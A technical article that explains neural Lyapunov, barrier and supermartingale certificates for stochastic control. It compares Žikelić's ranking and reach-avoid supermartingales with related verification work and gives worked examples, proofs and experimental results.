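# Đorđe Žikelić's neural supermartingales compared with parallel work on learned certificates

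## Neural Lyapunov and barrier functions, and what randomness changes

A neural certificate is a neural network that serves as a proof about a controlled system, such as a pendulum, a drone or a car. One network, the policy, takes the system's state as input and outputs an action. A second network, the certificate, assigns a number to every state. If that number meets certain conditions at each state (for example, that it always falls after one step), a theorem guarantees that the system behaves as required for as long as it runs. Control theorists have used such functions since Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of the 1890s, mostly finding them by hand. Researchers began training them as neural networks only recently, and extended this to systems with random disturbances later.

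Đorđe Žikelić, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, works on neural certificates for systems with randomness, mainly with Mathias Lechner, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger. Alessandro Abate at Oxford, Mirco Giacobbe and their colleagues came to neural certificates from work on deterministic systems and program analysis. Thom Badings, Wietze Koops, Sebastian Junges and Nils Jansen published a logarithmic variant of Žikelić's certificates in 2025.

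All of them start from the lack of guarantees in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. A high average reward proves nothing about what the policy will do from a particular state. Constrained reinforcement learning adds safety limits to the training goal, but it aims to meet them in expectation and gives no guarantee, as Zikelic (2025) points out in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*. Testing can't provide a guarantee either, because a continuous state space has infinitely many states and a test visits finitely many.

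### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Take a deterministic system with the policy already built in, so that state x leads to state f(x), and suppose that 0 is a rest point. A Lyapunov function is a continuous function V with

V(0) = 0, and for every other x: V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x).

The usual intuition is that V acts like energy, and a system that keeps losing energy ends up at rest. In continuous time, where f gives the direction of motion, the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, so V falls at every instant along the trajectory.

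For a one-dimensional example, let the state halve at each step, f(x) = x/2, and let V(x) = x². Each step changes V by x²/4 − x², which is negative everywhere except at 0, so the system converges to 0. A level set of V, the set of states where V is at most some value c, is also invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside never leaves, because V never increases. For c = 4, this set is the interval from −2 to 2. When the conditions hold only in some region, engineers look for the largest level set that fits inside it, because every trajectory from there converges. The full set of starting states that converge is called the region of attraction.

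A barrier function proves safety and makes no claim about arrival. In the version that Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use, a function B is nonnegative only at safe states, and wherever B(x) ≥ 0 it satisfies

∇B(x)·f(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. (With a free control input, some admissible action must achieve this.) B may shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero, so it never crosses. For the continuous system in which x moves at speed −x, with states beyond ±3 unsafe, B(x) = 4 − x² works: its rate of change is 2x², which is never negative. Anything that starts between −2 and 2 stays there.

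The hard part is finding V or B. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search by convex optimisation, but generally only for polynomial systems and polynomial certificates. The motivating example in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) is a two-variable system with polynomial dynamics that is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions, including ones that are not polynomials.

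### The learner-verifier loop

The method that Žikelić's group later adapted took its standard form in work by Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They train a Lyapunov network and a control function together. The loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, averages two penalties over sampled states,

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x)),

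and adds V(0)². It is zero when no sampled state violates the conditions. Control functions trained from random starting values tend to go wrong, so the learner begins from a standard linear controller, while the Lyapunov network can start at random.

Zero loss on the samples leaves open what happens between them. Chang and colleagues therefore pass the candidate to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it has a solution. The solver receives the negation of what they want to prove:

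(x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε) and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0).

The formula writes out V and f in full, including every tanh in the network. If their solver, dReal, reports that no solution exists, then none does, and the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the chosen region outside a tiny ball around the origin. Otherwise, dReal returns a state that satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula. They add this counterexample to the training data without a label and resume training. Because of the loosening, it may be a false alarm, but a false alarm only adds a training point and can't cause a bad certificate to be accepted.

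On four control problems, the certified regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear controller. The solver's checking time rose more than 700-fold from the inverted pendulum (two state variables) to a two-link balancing robot (four). For the robot and a six-variable model of a hovering ducted fan, Chang and colleagues had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the guarantee in those two cases is a little weaker than the theorem's.

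Abate, Daniele Ahmed, Giacobbe and Andrea Peruffo built the same kind of loop in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2021). With Alec Edwards they turned it into a software tool, Fossil, which produces both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. For a barrier function, the negated formula is satisfied by an unsafe state where B(x) ≥ 0, or by a safe state where B(x) ≥ 0 and the condition on the rate of change fails. The choice of solver depends on the functions involved, since Z3 handles polynomials and dReal also handles functions such as tanh and sine. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) extends Fossil to combined requirements, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set and then remaining in a final region. The systems they study are deterministic and run in continuous time.

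### How large a system the deterministic method can verify

Most recent progress has come from replacing the solver. An SMT solver works on the exact nonlinear formula and makes little use of graphics processors. Newer verifiers compute bounds instead. Over a small box of states, they enclose the network and the dynamics between two linear functions, which are easy to minimise. If the lower function proves the condition, the box is verified; if not, the verifier splits the box and tries again, a procedure known as branch and bound. The best-known such program is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reports that it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

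An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's on the systems that they could verify. Vertovec and colleagues, including Abate and Badings, gave identical barrier networks to dReal and to their own linear-bound method. dReal took 635 seconds to check a network with two layers of 64 neurons, and their method took 1.7 seconds. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, dReal ran out of time, and their method finished in 145 seconds on an old consumer graphics card.

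In the slowest benchmark from the same experiments, the method examined over three million regions and took 2,147 seconds, although the network again had only two layers of 64 neurons. A network of that size took under two seconds elsewhere, so the difference must come from the system being controlled. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which runs branch and bound on graphics processors for six systems, notes that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables and may become intractable. For certificates built from ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, Yarbrough and colleagues have proved that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP no method will be fast on every instance. Their tool splits the state space into the regions where the network is exactly linear and checks them in parallel. They report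 proofs for systems that the leading verifiers could not handle.

The systems have grown much less than the networks. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, test on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, both already among Chang's benchmarks. They check the decrease condition cell by cell with mixed-integer programming and leave out a small neighbourhood of the rest point, so they prove convergence to the neighbourhood but not to the point. The α,β-CROWN tutorial's example of a harder case is a planar quadrotor, usually modelled with six variables. For that system, a model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

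### What random disturbances change

Now let the halving system receive a random push at each step,

x' = x/2 + w,

where x' is the next state and w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. From x = 2 the next state centres on 1, but with a probability of about 16% it lands outside the interval from −2 to 2, which was invariant a moment ago. A wider interval doesn't help. A normal push can be arbitrarily large, so the system can leave any bounded level set, and at every state some push makes V rise. The deterministic conditions have no solution here, however well a network trains.

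If the disturbance is bounded, we can require the certificate to decrease even under the worst disturbance. With w between −1 and 1, the interval from −2 to 2 is invariant again. Li and colleagues give a condition of this kind that α,β-CROWN can check. But a worst-case proof ignores how likely each disturbance is, and it can't express a requirement such as reaching the target with probability 95%.

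The alternative is to require only that V decrease on average. In the example with normal pushes, the expected value of V(x') is x²/4 + 1, which is at least 2 less than x² when |x| ≥ 2. Close to 0, the noise dominates and V rises on average. The condition can therefore hold only outside a target region around the rest point, and it can prove that the system reaches that region.

Probability theory has a name for a quantity that never rises on average. A sequence of random variables X₀, X₁, X₂, … is a supermartingale if the expected next value, given everything so far, is at most the present one:

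E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₀, …, Xₜ] ≤ Xₜ.

The values of V along a trajectory, frozen once the trajectory enters the target, form such a sequence. Level sets are no longer walls, but when the values are nonnegative a classical result, the maximal inequality, limits how likely the process is to climb over them. For every λ > 0,

P(sup Xₜ ≥ λ) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

The probability that the process ever reaches λ is at most its expected starting value divided by λ. For example, a gambler who brings one euro to a fair or losing game and can't borrow has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding twenty euros. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) includes a short proof. If the process is stopped when it first reaches λ, its expected value is still at most E[X₀], and the stopped runs contribute at least λ times the probability of having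 stopped. Dividing by λ gives the inequality for any finite number of steps, and taking a limit extends it to all time.

How tight a bound the inequality gives depends on the function. If the noisy system starts at x = 3, V(x) = x² gives a bound of 9/36, or 25%, on the probability that it gets 6 or more away from 0 before it comes within 2. The function exp(x²/4) also falls in expectation outside the target, and it lowers the bound to about 0.12%. However, it rises from 9.5 at x = 3 to about 8,100 at x = 6, which is an awkward range for a neural network to fit.

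These ideas all predate their use with neural networks. In the 1960s, Harold Kushner gave stability conditions for random systems based on expected decrease. In 2004, Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas introduced stochastic barrier functions, which start at 1 or below, are at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set and never increase in expectation. The maximal inequality then guarantees safety with probability at least p. In 2013, Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan applied ranking supermartingales to programs that make random choices. These decrease in expectation by a fixed amount per step, which proves that the program terminates with probability 1. Automated searches for such certificates mostly produced polynomials, as they had for deterministic systems.

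Žikelić's group joined the two lines of work. In their reach-avoid paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2023, Žikelić and colleagues credit three papers on deterministic systems for the algorithm: *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) by Spencer Richards, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause, Chang's *Neural Lyapunov Control*, and *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* by Abate's group. They name the last two as the source of the learner-verifier framework; Richards and his co-authors had checked their conditions only by sampling. The reference list also includes *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (2021), in which Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy had already learned ranking supermartingales, but for programs rather than control.

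## Žikelić's ranking and reach-avoid supermartingales

In a December 2025 talk, Žikelić listed five requirements for a method that produces neural controllers. It should run fully automatically and handle general continuous systems, not only polynomial ones. Its guarantees should be hard, not estimates from samples, and should extend over long or even infinite time horizons. It should also account for random disturbances, since a proof needs a model of the system and the model may be imprecise or noisy. On his closing slide, he described the goal as safe autonomy, "towards guaranteed safe AI", meaning AI systems with a proof of safety relative to a model of the world. The neural Lyapunov methods in the previous section do not account for random disturbances.

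### Ranking supermartingales

The group's first certificate for random systems appears in Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2022. In state x, the policy π picks the action π(x), a disturbance w follows a known probability distribution, and the next state is f(x, π(x), w). A continuous function V is a ranking supermartingale (RSM) for a target set if V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere and, for some fixed ε > 0,

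E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target.

If such a V exists, the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. If no disturbance can then push the system out of the target, V also proves stability.

The stochastic Lyapunov functions that Kushner studied can decrease by any amount in expectation, but they must equal exactly 0 throughout the target, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. An RSM drops this condition but has a slightly stricter one on the expected decrease, which must be at least a fixed ε. An RSM must also be nonnegative, which is easy to ensure on a closed and bounded state space. The network has a lowest value −m there, and adding m to V makes it nonnegative without affecting the decrease.

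The fixed ε also bounds the expected time to reach the target. V starts at V(x), loses at least ε per step on average until the system reaches the target, and can't fall below zero, so the expected time is at most V(x)/ε steps. The probability of needing t steps or more is therefore at most V(x)/(εt). For systems with steps of bounded size, Lechner and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks exponentially in t. To show why the time matters, they give the example of a car going far too fast, where it isn't enough for the speed to return to the legal limit eventually.

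They tested the method on two noisy systems with two state variables each: a linear system with limited control inputs and an inverted pendulum. For each, they first trained a policy by reinforcement learning and then searched for an RSM with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The learner-verifier loop found a valid RSM after four rounds for the linear system and two for the pendulum.

An RSM proves that a system reaches its target, but not that it gets there safely. If a drone hits a wall and then flies on to its landing pad, it has still reached the target, and the RSM conditions don't distinguish this run from one without a collision.

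### Reach-avoid supermartingales

The reach-avoid paper by Žikelić and colleagues adds the route. The user supplies an unsafe set and a probability p below 1. A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

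For example, if p = 95%, V must be at least 20 on the unsafe set. The theorem is that, from every initial state, the system then has probability at least p of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set.

The proof tracks V along a trajectory until the trajectory first reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). From then on, the recorded value is fixed at 0 in the first case and 1/(1 − p) in the second. This process is a nonnegative supermartingale. Before stopping, condition 4 makes the expected next value of V at least ε lower than the current one, and replacing V with 0 or 1/(1 − p) can only lower the recorded value further. After stopping, the value is constant.

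Next, the proof shows that the process stops. Doob's supermartingale convergence theorem states that every nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1. This one can't converge to a value between 0 and 1/(1 − p), because it decreases by at least ε per step on average as long as it is running. By the argument about time in the previous subsection, it also stops within 1/ε steps on average, because it starts at 1 or below. So with probability 1, each run ends either at the target or at the level 1/(1 − p).

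By the maximal inequality with λ = 1/(1 − p), the probability that V ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most V(x₀)·(1 − p), where x₀ is the initial state. Condition 2 gives V(x₀) ≤ 1, so this probability is at most 1 − p. The remaining runs, which have probability at least p, reach the target with V below 1/(1 − p) throughout. They avoid the unsafe set because condition 3 requires V to be at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.

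Arrival thus depends on ε, and avoidance on the ratio between the two levels. Each part alone gives an older certificate. If there is no unsafe set, condition 3 requires nothing, and if condition 4 also holds everywhere outside the target, V is an RSM and proves arrival with probability 1. If there is no target and ε = 0, V is the stochastic barrier function of Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, which proves only safety. Here ε must be zero because a nonnegative quantity can't keep decreasing by a fixed amount.

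The definition excludes p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − p) would then be a division by zero. As p approaches 1, the value required of V on the unsafe set grows without limit, but a continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a finite maximum. High probabilities below 1 are already hard to guarantee. For 99.99%, the network's output must be at most 1 on the initial states and at least 10,000 on the unsafe ones.

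### An example on the integers

To automate the search, Žikelić assumes a closed and bounded state space and Lipschitz continuous dynamics (which limit how fast the next state can change with the present one). The theorem also covers simpler systems, such as a random walk on the nonnegative integers. Suppose the walk starts at 1 and at each step moves down by 1 with probability 0.75 or up by 1 with probability 0.25. The target is 0, and every state from 10 upwards is unsafe.

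Try V(x) = x. It is nonnegative and equals 1 at the start. The expected next value is

0.75(x − 1) + 0.25(x + 1) = x − 0.5,

so condition 4 holds with ε = 0.5. The lowest value on the unsafe set is 10, and 1/(1 − p) = 10 gives p = 0.9. The walk reaches 0 before 10 with probability at least 90%. As an RSM, the same function proves that the walk reaches 0 with probability 1, in two steps on average, but that counts the runs that pass through 10 as successes.

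Now try V(x) = 2^(x−1), which also equals 1 at the start. The expected next value is

0.75 · 2^(x−2) + 0.25 · 2^x = 0.875 · 2^(x−1).

V decreases by an eighth of its value per step on average, and this expected decrease is at least 1/8 everywhere outside the target. V equals 512 at x = 10, so it certifies p = 1 − 1/512, or about 0.998.

The probability that this walk reaches 10 before 0 is exactly (3 − 1)/(3¹⁰ − 1), or 1 in 29,524, so the system fails about 0.003% of the time. The two certificates only bound the failure probability at 10% and 0.2%. A low certified probability of success therefore doesn't show that the controller is bad, since the certificate function may be poorly chosen.

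A better choice is V(x) = (b^x − 1)/(b − 1), which is a RASM for any b between 1 and 3. Its bound approaches the true value as b approaches 3, but at b = 3 the expected decrease is zero and condition 4 fails. When b is near 3, V rises from 1 to nearly 30,000 in nine steps, the same awkward range that exp(x²/4) had in the previous section. The logarithmic RASMs of Badings and colleagues, covered in the next section, avoid this range by having the network output the logarithm of V.

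### Training and the 2023 experiments

For realistic systems nobody can guess V, so Žikelić and colleagues train it together with the policy, as two neural networks with a shared loss. The first three terms correspond to conditions 2 to 4:

- The initial term is the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 at any stored initial state.
- The unsafe term is the largest amount by which V falls short of 1/(1 − p) at any stored unsafe state.
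- For the decrease term, the learner draws N random disturbances at each stored state outside the target and averages V over the N resulting next states. The penalty is the amount by which this average, plus a margin, exceeds V(x).
- A final term penalises both networks if their Lipschitz constants (bounds on how fast the output can change with the input) exceed a threshold.

Condition 1 needs no penalty, because the certificate's last layer applies a function that is always positive. The margin and the Lipschitz term are included because the verifier checks condition 4 only at grid points. As in Chang's loop, the violations it finds are added to the stored states. In their implementation, Žikelić and colleagues also add a term that pulls the lowest point of V into the target, which they found sometimes keeps the policy from drifting away from its task.

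Because the decrease term uses a sample average, the loss can stay above zero even for a valid RASM. Žikelić and his coauthors show that the loss tends to zero as the number of samples N grows, provided the certificate passes the verifier's checks and the Lipschitz constants are below the threshold. The guarantee comes from the verifier, which computes a rigorous upper bound on the expected value.

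Training two networks at once from random starting values can be unstable, so the policy goes through 100 rounds of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, before the loop begins. The reward is +1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.

The experiments used three tasks with two state variables each: the linear system, the noisy pendulum, and a task in which an agent has to pass between two obstacles. Žikelić and colleagues ran the loop for up to three hours at each of several values of p and reported the highest value they could verify. No other method gave reach-avoid guarantees over an infinite horizon for such systems, so they built a baseline from their own earlier work. They trained an RSM without a safety condition, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the initial states, and calculated p from its lowest value on the unsafe set.

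In a second experiment, they trained the policy for only 20 rounds of PPO and then tried to repair it. They first kept this weak policy fixed and searched only for a certificate, then let the loop adjust both networks.

| Task | Adapted RSM | RASM | Weak policy, kept fixed | Weak policy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 2D system | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed | failed |
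| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

These results are from 2023, and later methods have surpassed them. The gap between the first two columns is still informative because both methods use the same argument about levels and differ only in whether safety enters during training or afterwards. On the pendulum, this difference nearly doubles the certified probability. Differences of a few points are less informative. On the linear system, the repaired policy ended up with a better guarantee than the policy with five times as much pre-training, so part of each figure must be due to the particular training run.

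The repair results also show how much the method depends on the initial policy. PPO with a reward made for the task did not produce a verifiable policy in 20 rounds, and for the pendulum the loop could not repair the policy enough to verify it. The failures with a fixed policy are harder to interpret, since they could mean either that the policy is unsafe or that it is safe but the method failed to find a certificate.

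### Tasks with several stages

Long tasks are harder to certify in one piece. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, split a task into a graph of smaller reach-avoid tasks, train a policy and a RASM for each edge, and multiply the certified probabilities along a path. They test this on a square of nine rooms, where an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall. The direct method, applied to the whole task at once, failed. A chain of three policies, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, gave an overall guarantee of 33.0%. This bound is probably very loose, since the agent never hit a wall in the simulated runs that they plot.

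Small losses compound when probabilities are multiplied, so they also derived a tighter bound from the same certificates. If V shrinks in expectation by at least a factor γ < 1 per step, and the system needs at least N steps to go from an initial state to an unsafe one, then the failure probability is at most (1 − p)·γ^N instead of 1 − p. Any RASM has such a γ. In the integer walk with V(x) = x, γ is 0.95 and N is 9, which raises the guarantee from 90% to 93.7%. In their own setting, with γ = 0.99, certifying about 99.9% requires an unsafe level of roughly 100, compared with 1,000 for the original bound.

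### Monitoring a system after deployment

These proofs hold for the model. If the real system behaves differently, the certificate may no longer be valid, and sometimes there is no model. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, study deterministic systems without a model. They start with a policy and a neural barrier function that another method has trained, and monitor both while the system runs. Their monitor uses two successive observations to estimate how fast the barrier function is changing, and flags every state where a barrier condition fails. The flagged states become new training data for both networks.

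In one test by Yu and colleagues, a delivery drone flies among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time. Retraining on actual safety violations alone raised this to 96.61%, and also retraining on violations of the barrier conditions raised it to 99.13%, with fewer flagged states. Barrier conditions often fail before a collision, so they can flag states that lead to one. Yu and colleagues state that the repair carries no guarantee. After retraining, the condition on the barrier function's rate of change still failed about 9% of the time, so the function does not prove that the policy is safe. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

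When disturbances are random, monitoring becomes a statistical problem, because a single rise in V doesn't show that the certificate has failed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presented the first method for this setting. Giacobbe, from the Oxford line of work, collaborated on it with Žikelić, who was by then at Nanyang Technological University.

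Their monitor bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of its wealth before each observation, winning if V turns out higher than the expected-decrease condition allows on average and losing otherwise. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. Like the one-euro gambler's money in the previous section, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, and the user can choose another false-alarm rate by moving this threshold. The method works for RSMs, RASMs, barrier functions and the certificates for infinite behaviour that a later section covers.

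How often the monitor detects a real violation depends on the betting strategy. In 18 settings based on three classical control systems, it raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs when bets relied on earlier observations from nearby states, and in 29.7% when bets weighted all past observations equally. Violations are often confined to one region of the state space, so an average over the whole trajectory hides them. Giacobbe and colleagues also changed the dynamics for 16 controllers with logarithmic RASMs. When the monitor tested only whether V still did not increase on average, it raised alarms in 43.1% of those runs with the first strategy and 10.7% with the second.

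The absence of an alarm from the monitor is weak evidence that a certificate still holds. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller's input by 5%, the condition failed at every step, yet each version of the monitor missed the failure in more than half of the 50 runs. With a 20% reduction, every run led to an alarm, but the median delay was between 1,349 and 2,264 observations, which may be too long for a vehicle. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm, such as switching to a backup controller or repairing the policy, to future work.

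## How the groups check a learned certificate

The guarantees in the previous section depend on a verifier that can prove a condition holds at every state using finitely many checks. Verification is harder for a supermartingale than for a Lyapunov function, because the decrease condition contains an expected value over random disturbances, and the expected output of a deep network generally has no closed-form expression. Žikelić's group and Badings's group divide both the states and the disturbances into small cells and compute bounds that hold throughout each cell. Abate, Giacobbe and their colleagues began with SMT solvers, which don't need cells but can't handle large networks.

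### Checking a grid of points

The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues tests the decrease condition at the centre of each cell and adds a safety margin for the rest of the cell. Suppose that every state x in a cell lies within distance τ of the centre c, where distance means the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics. Moving from c to x changes the action by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)·τ. For the same disturbance, the next state then changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and the value of V there by at most τK, where

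K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

V(x) may itself be lower than V(c), by up to τL_V. It is therefore enough to check that

E[V(f(c, π(c), w))] < V(c) − τ(K + L_V).

If this condition holds at the centre of a cell, V decreases in expectation throughout the cell. There are finitely many cells, so the smallest margin by which any cell satisfies the condition is positive and can serve as the fixed ε in the definition of a RASM.

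Badings, Koops and colleagues reduce the margin to τK in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). They replace V(c) − τL_V with a lower bound on V over the whole cell. They compute this bound by interval bound propagation, which passes the cell's range in each coordinate through the network layer by layer. They use the same technique to check the conditions on initial and unsafe states.

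To bound the expected value of V after one step, the verifier also splits the set of possible disturbances into cells. It bounds the highest value that V can take after a disturbance from each cell, multiplies this by the cell's probability and adds up the results. For example, in the system x' = x/2 + w, with w uniform between −1 and 1 and V(x) = x², the exact expected next value of V from x = 2 is 1.33. Two equal cells give a bound of 2.5, and twelve give 1.50. The bound is never below the true expected value, so a coarse split can make the verifier reject a valid certificate but not accept an invalid one.

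If the condition fails at a cell's centre even without the margin, the candidate is wrong, and the learner needs that state as a counterexample. If a cell fails only because of the margin, splitting it into smaller cells may help. The verifier of Badings and colleagues splits only such cells, by a factor that depends on how badly each one failed. Žikelić's group had already used local refinement in a 2023 paper on stability.

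### Why high probabilities are expensive

A RASM has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance D apart, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1)/D.

For p = 99.9999% and D = 1, that is 999,999. Suppose the policy and dynamics add nothing to this, so K is also about a million. Where V is at most 1, it can't fall by more than 1, so the margin τK must be below 1 and τ below a millionth. At that resolution, a two-dimensional region of area 1 takes about a trillion cells.

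Badings and colleagues therefore let the network output the logarithm of a RASM. The value required on the unsafe set drops from a million to log(1,000,000), or 13.8, and so does the minimum Lipschitz constant at distance 1. A continuous function V is a logarithmic RASM (logRASM) if it meets three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) at every unsafe state.
3. For some fixed ε > 0, log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), w)))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target where V(x) < log(1/(1 − p)).

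V may be negative, since exp(V) is positive anyway. To see that exp(V) is a RASM, apply the exponential to each condition. The first two become exp(V) ≤ 1 and exp(V) ≥ 1/(1 − p), as required. The third becomes

E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), w)))] ≤ e^(−ε) · exp(V(x)),

so exp(V) shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step. On a closed and bounded state space, V has a lowest value v, so the decrease is never smaller than e^v · (1 − e^(−ε)). This is a fixed positive amount, which is what the RASM definition requires.

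The conversion also works in the other direction. Let U be a RASM that is positive everywhere. (If U is zero anywhere inside the target, it can be raised slightly there.) Where the decrease condition applies, U is at most 1/(1 − p), so a decrease of ε is at least a fraction ε(1 − p) of U's value. The logarithm of U then meets condition 3 with a smaller ε. The two kinds of certificate can therefore prove the same specifications for the same systems, and the advantage of the logarithm is in training and checking.

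For tasks with several stages, Žikelić and colleagues had used the same shrinking by a fixed fraction to define a multiplicative RASM and to derive the failure bound (1 − p)·γ^N given in the previous section. Badings and colleagues expect their techniques to work for multiplicative RASMs but did not test this.

### The decrease condition in logarithmic form

In the integer walk, V(x) = 2^(x−1) certified a success probability of 1 − 1/512. Its logarithm, 0.69·(x − 1), rises linearly from 0 at the start to 6.24 at the edge of the unsafe set, while V itself rises by 256 in the last step. Since the expected value of V falls by an eighth at each step, the logarithmic condition holds with ε = −log(0.875), or about 0.13.

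The line itself falls by 0.35 per step on average, much more than 0.13. By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp(V)] is at least E[V], so the logarithmic condition is stricter than the ordinary one for the same function V. The exponential gives extra weight to the rare steps in which V rises. The steeper line 2·(x − 1) falls by 1 per step on average, but its exponential nearly doubles in expectation, so it isn't a logRASM. Badings and colleagues found that in practice the benefit of the much smaller range outweighs the stricter condition.

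Taking logarithms also improves the grid check. Moving from the centre of a cell to another state in it changes V after the step by at most τK, so it multiplies exp(V) by at most e^(τK). The verifier can therefore use the margin τK in logarithmic form:

log E[exp(V(f(c, π(c), w)))] < V_low − τK,

where V_low is the lower bound on V over the cell. A verifier that treated exp(V) as an ordinary RASM would have to use a Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere, including near the unsafe set, where exp(V) is steepest. That constant is K/(1 − p).

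For example, let p = 99.99%, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and V_low = 5. The ordinary check requires the expected value of exp(V) after the step to be below

e⁵ − 0.001 · 200,000 = 148.4 − 200 = −51.6,

which is impossible for a positive quantity. The logarithmic check requires it to be below e^(5 − 0.02), or 145.5. For the ordinary check to allow 145.5 as well, τ would have to be about 0.000015. The cells would be more than 60 times narrower in each dimension, so a two-dimensional grid would need several thousand times as many.

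### Tighter Lipschitz bounds

The margin also depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the Lipschitz constants of the two networks. Computing a network's exact constant is intractable, so Žikelić's verifier multiplies the bounds for each layer. The product is a valid upper bound but often much too high, because it assumes the worst case in one layer feeds into the worst case in the next.

Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. It has inputs a and b, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(4a − b) and ReLU(−a + b), and an output that adds the first neuron to twice the second. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) A unit change in a can change the hidden neurons by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The output layer can double a change, so multiplying the two figures gives 10. But the doubling applies only to the second neuron, which accounts for 1 of the 5.

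Weighted norms correct for this by counting each neuron in proportion to its effect on later layers. Here the first neuron has a weight of 1/2, so the bound for the hidden layer falls to 4/2 + 1 = 3 and the product falls to 6. The algorithm computes the weights in one pass from the output back to the input, and Badings and colleagues prove that no other weights give a lower product.

The verifier can reduce the bound further by splitting the activation function, using a result by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet. Since ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, half of each layer's effect is linear. For that half, the verifier can multiply the layers' matrices before taking a norm, so that effects of opposite sign cancel. In the example, the combined matrix is (2, 1), whose norm is 2, and the bound becomes (2 + 6)/2 = 4. This is the exact constant, because raising a by 1 raises the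 output by 4 when only the first neuron is active.

For larger networks, the bounds on the Lipschitz constant are still loose. Badings and colleagues compared their bounds with those of LipBaB, a program that keeps improving its estimate as it runs. LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound than the one their method computes in 0.2 milliseconds once compiled. For the certificates from one difficult task, their average bound was 545, while LipBaB put the true constant between 92 and 421. The geometry of that task would allow a logRASM with a constant as low as 35, so the trained networks are also steeper than necessary. A RASM for the same task would need a constant of at least 2.5 million.

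### Results in two, three and four dimensions

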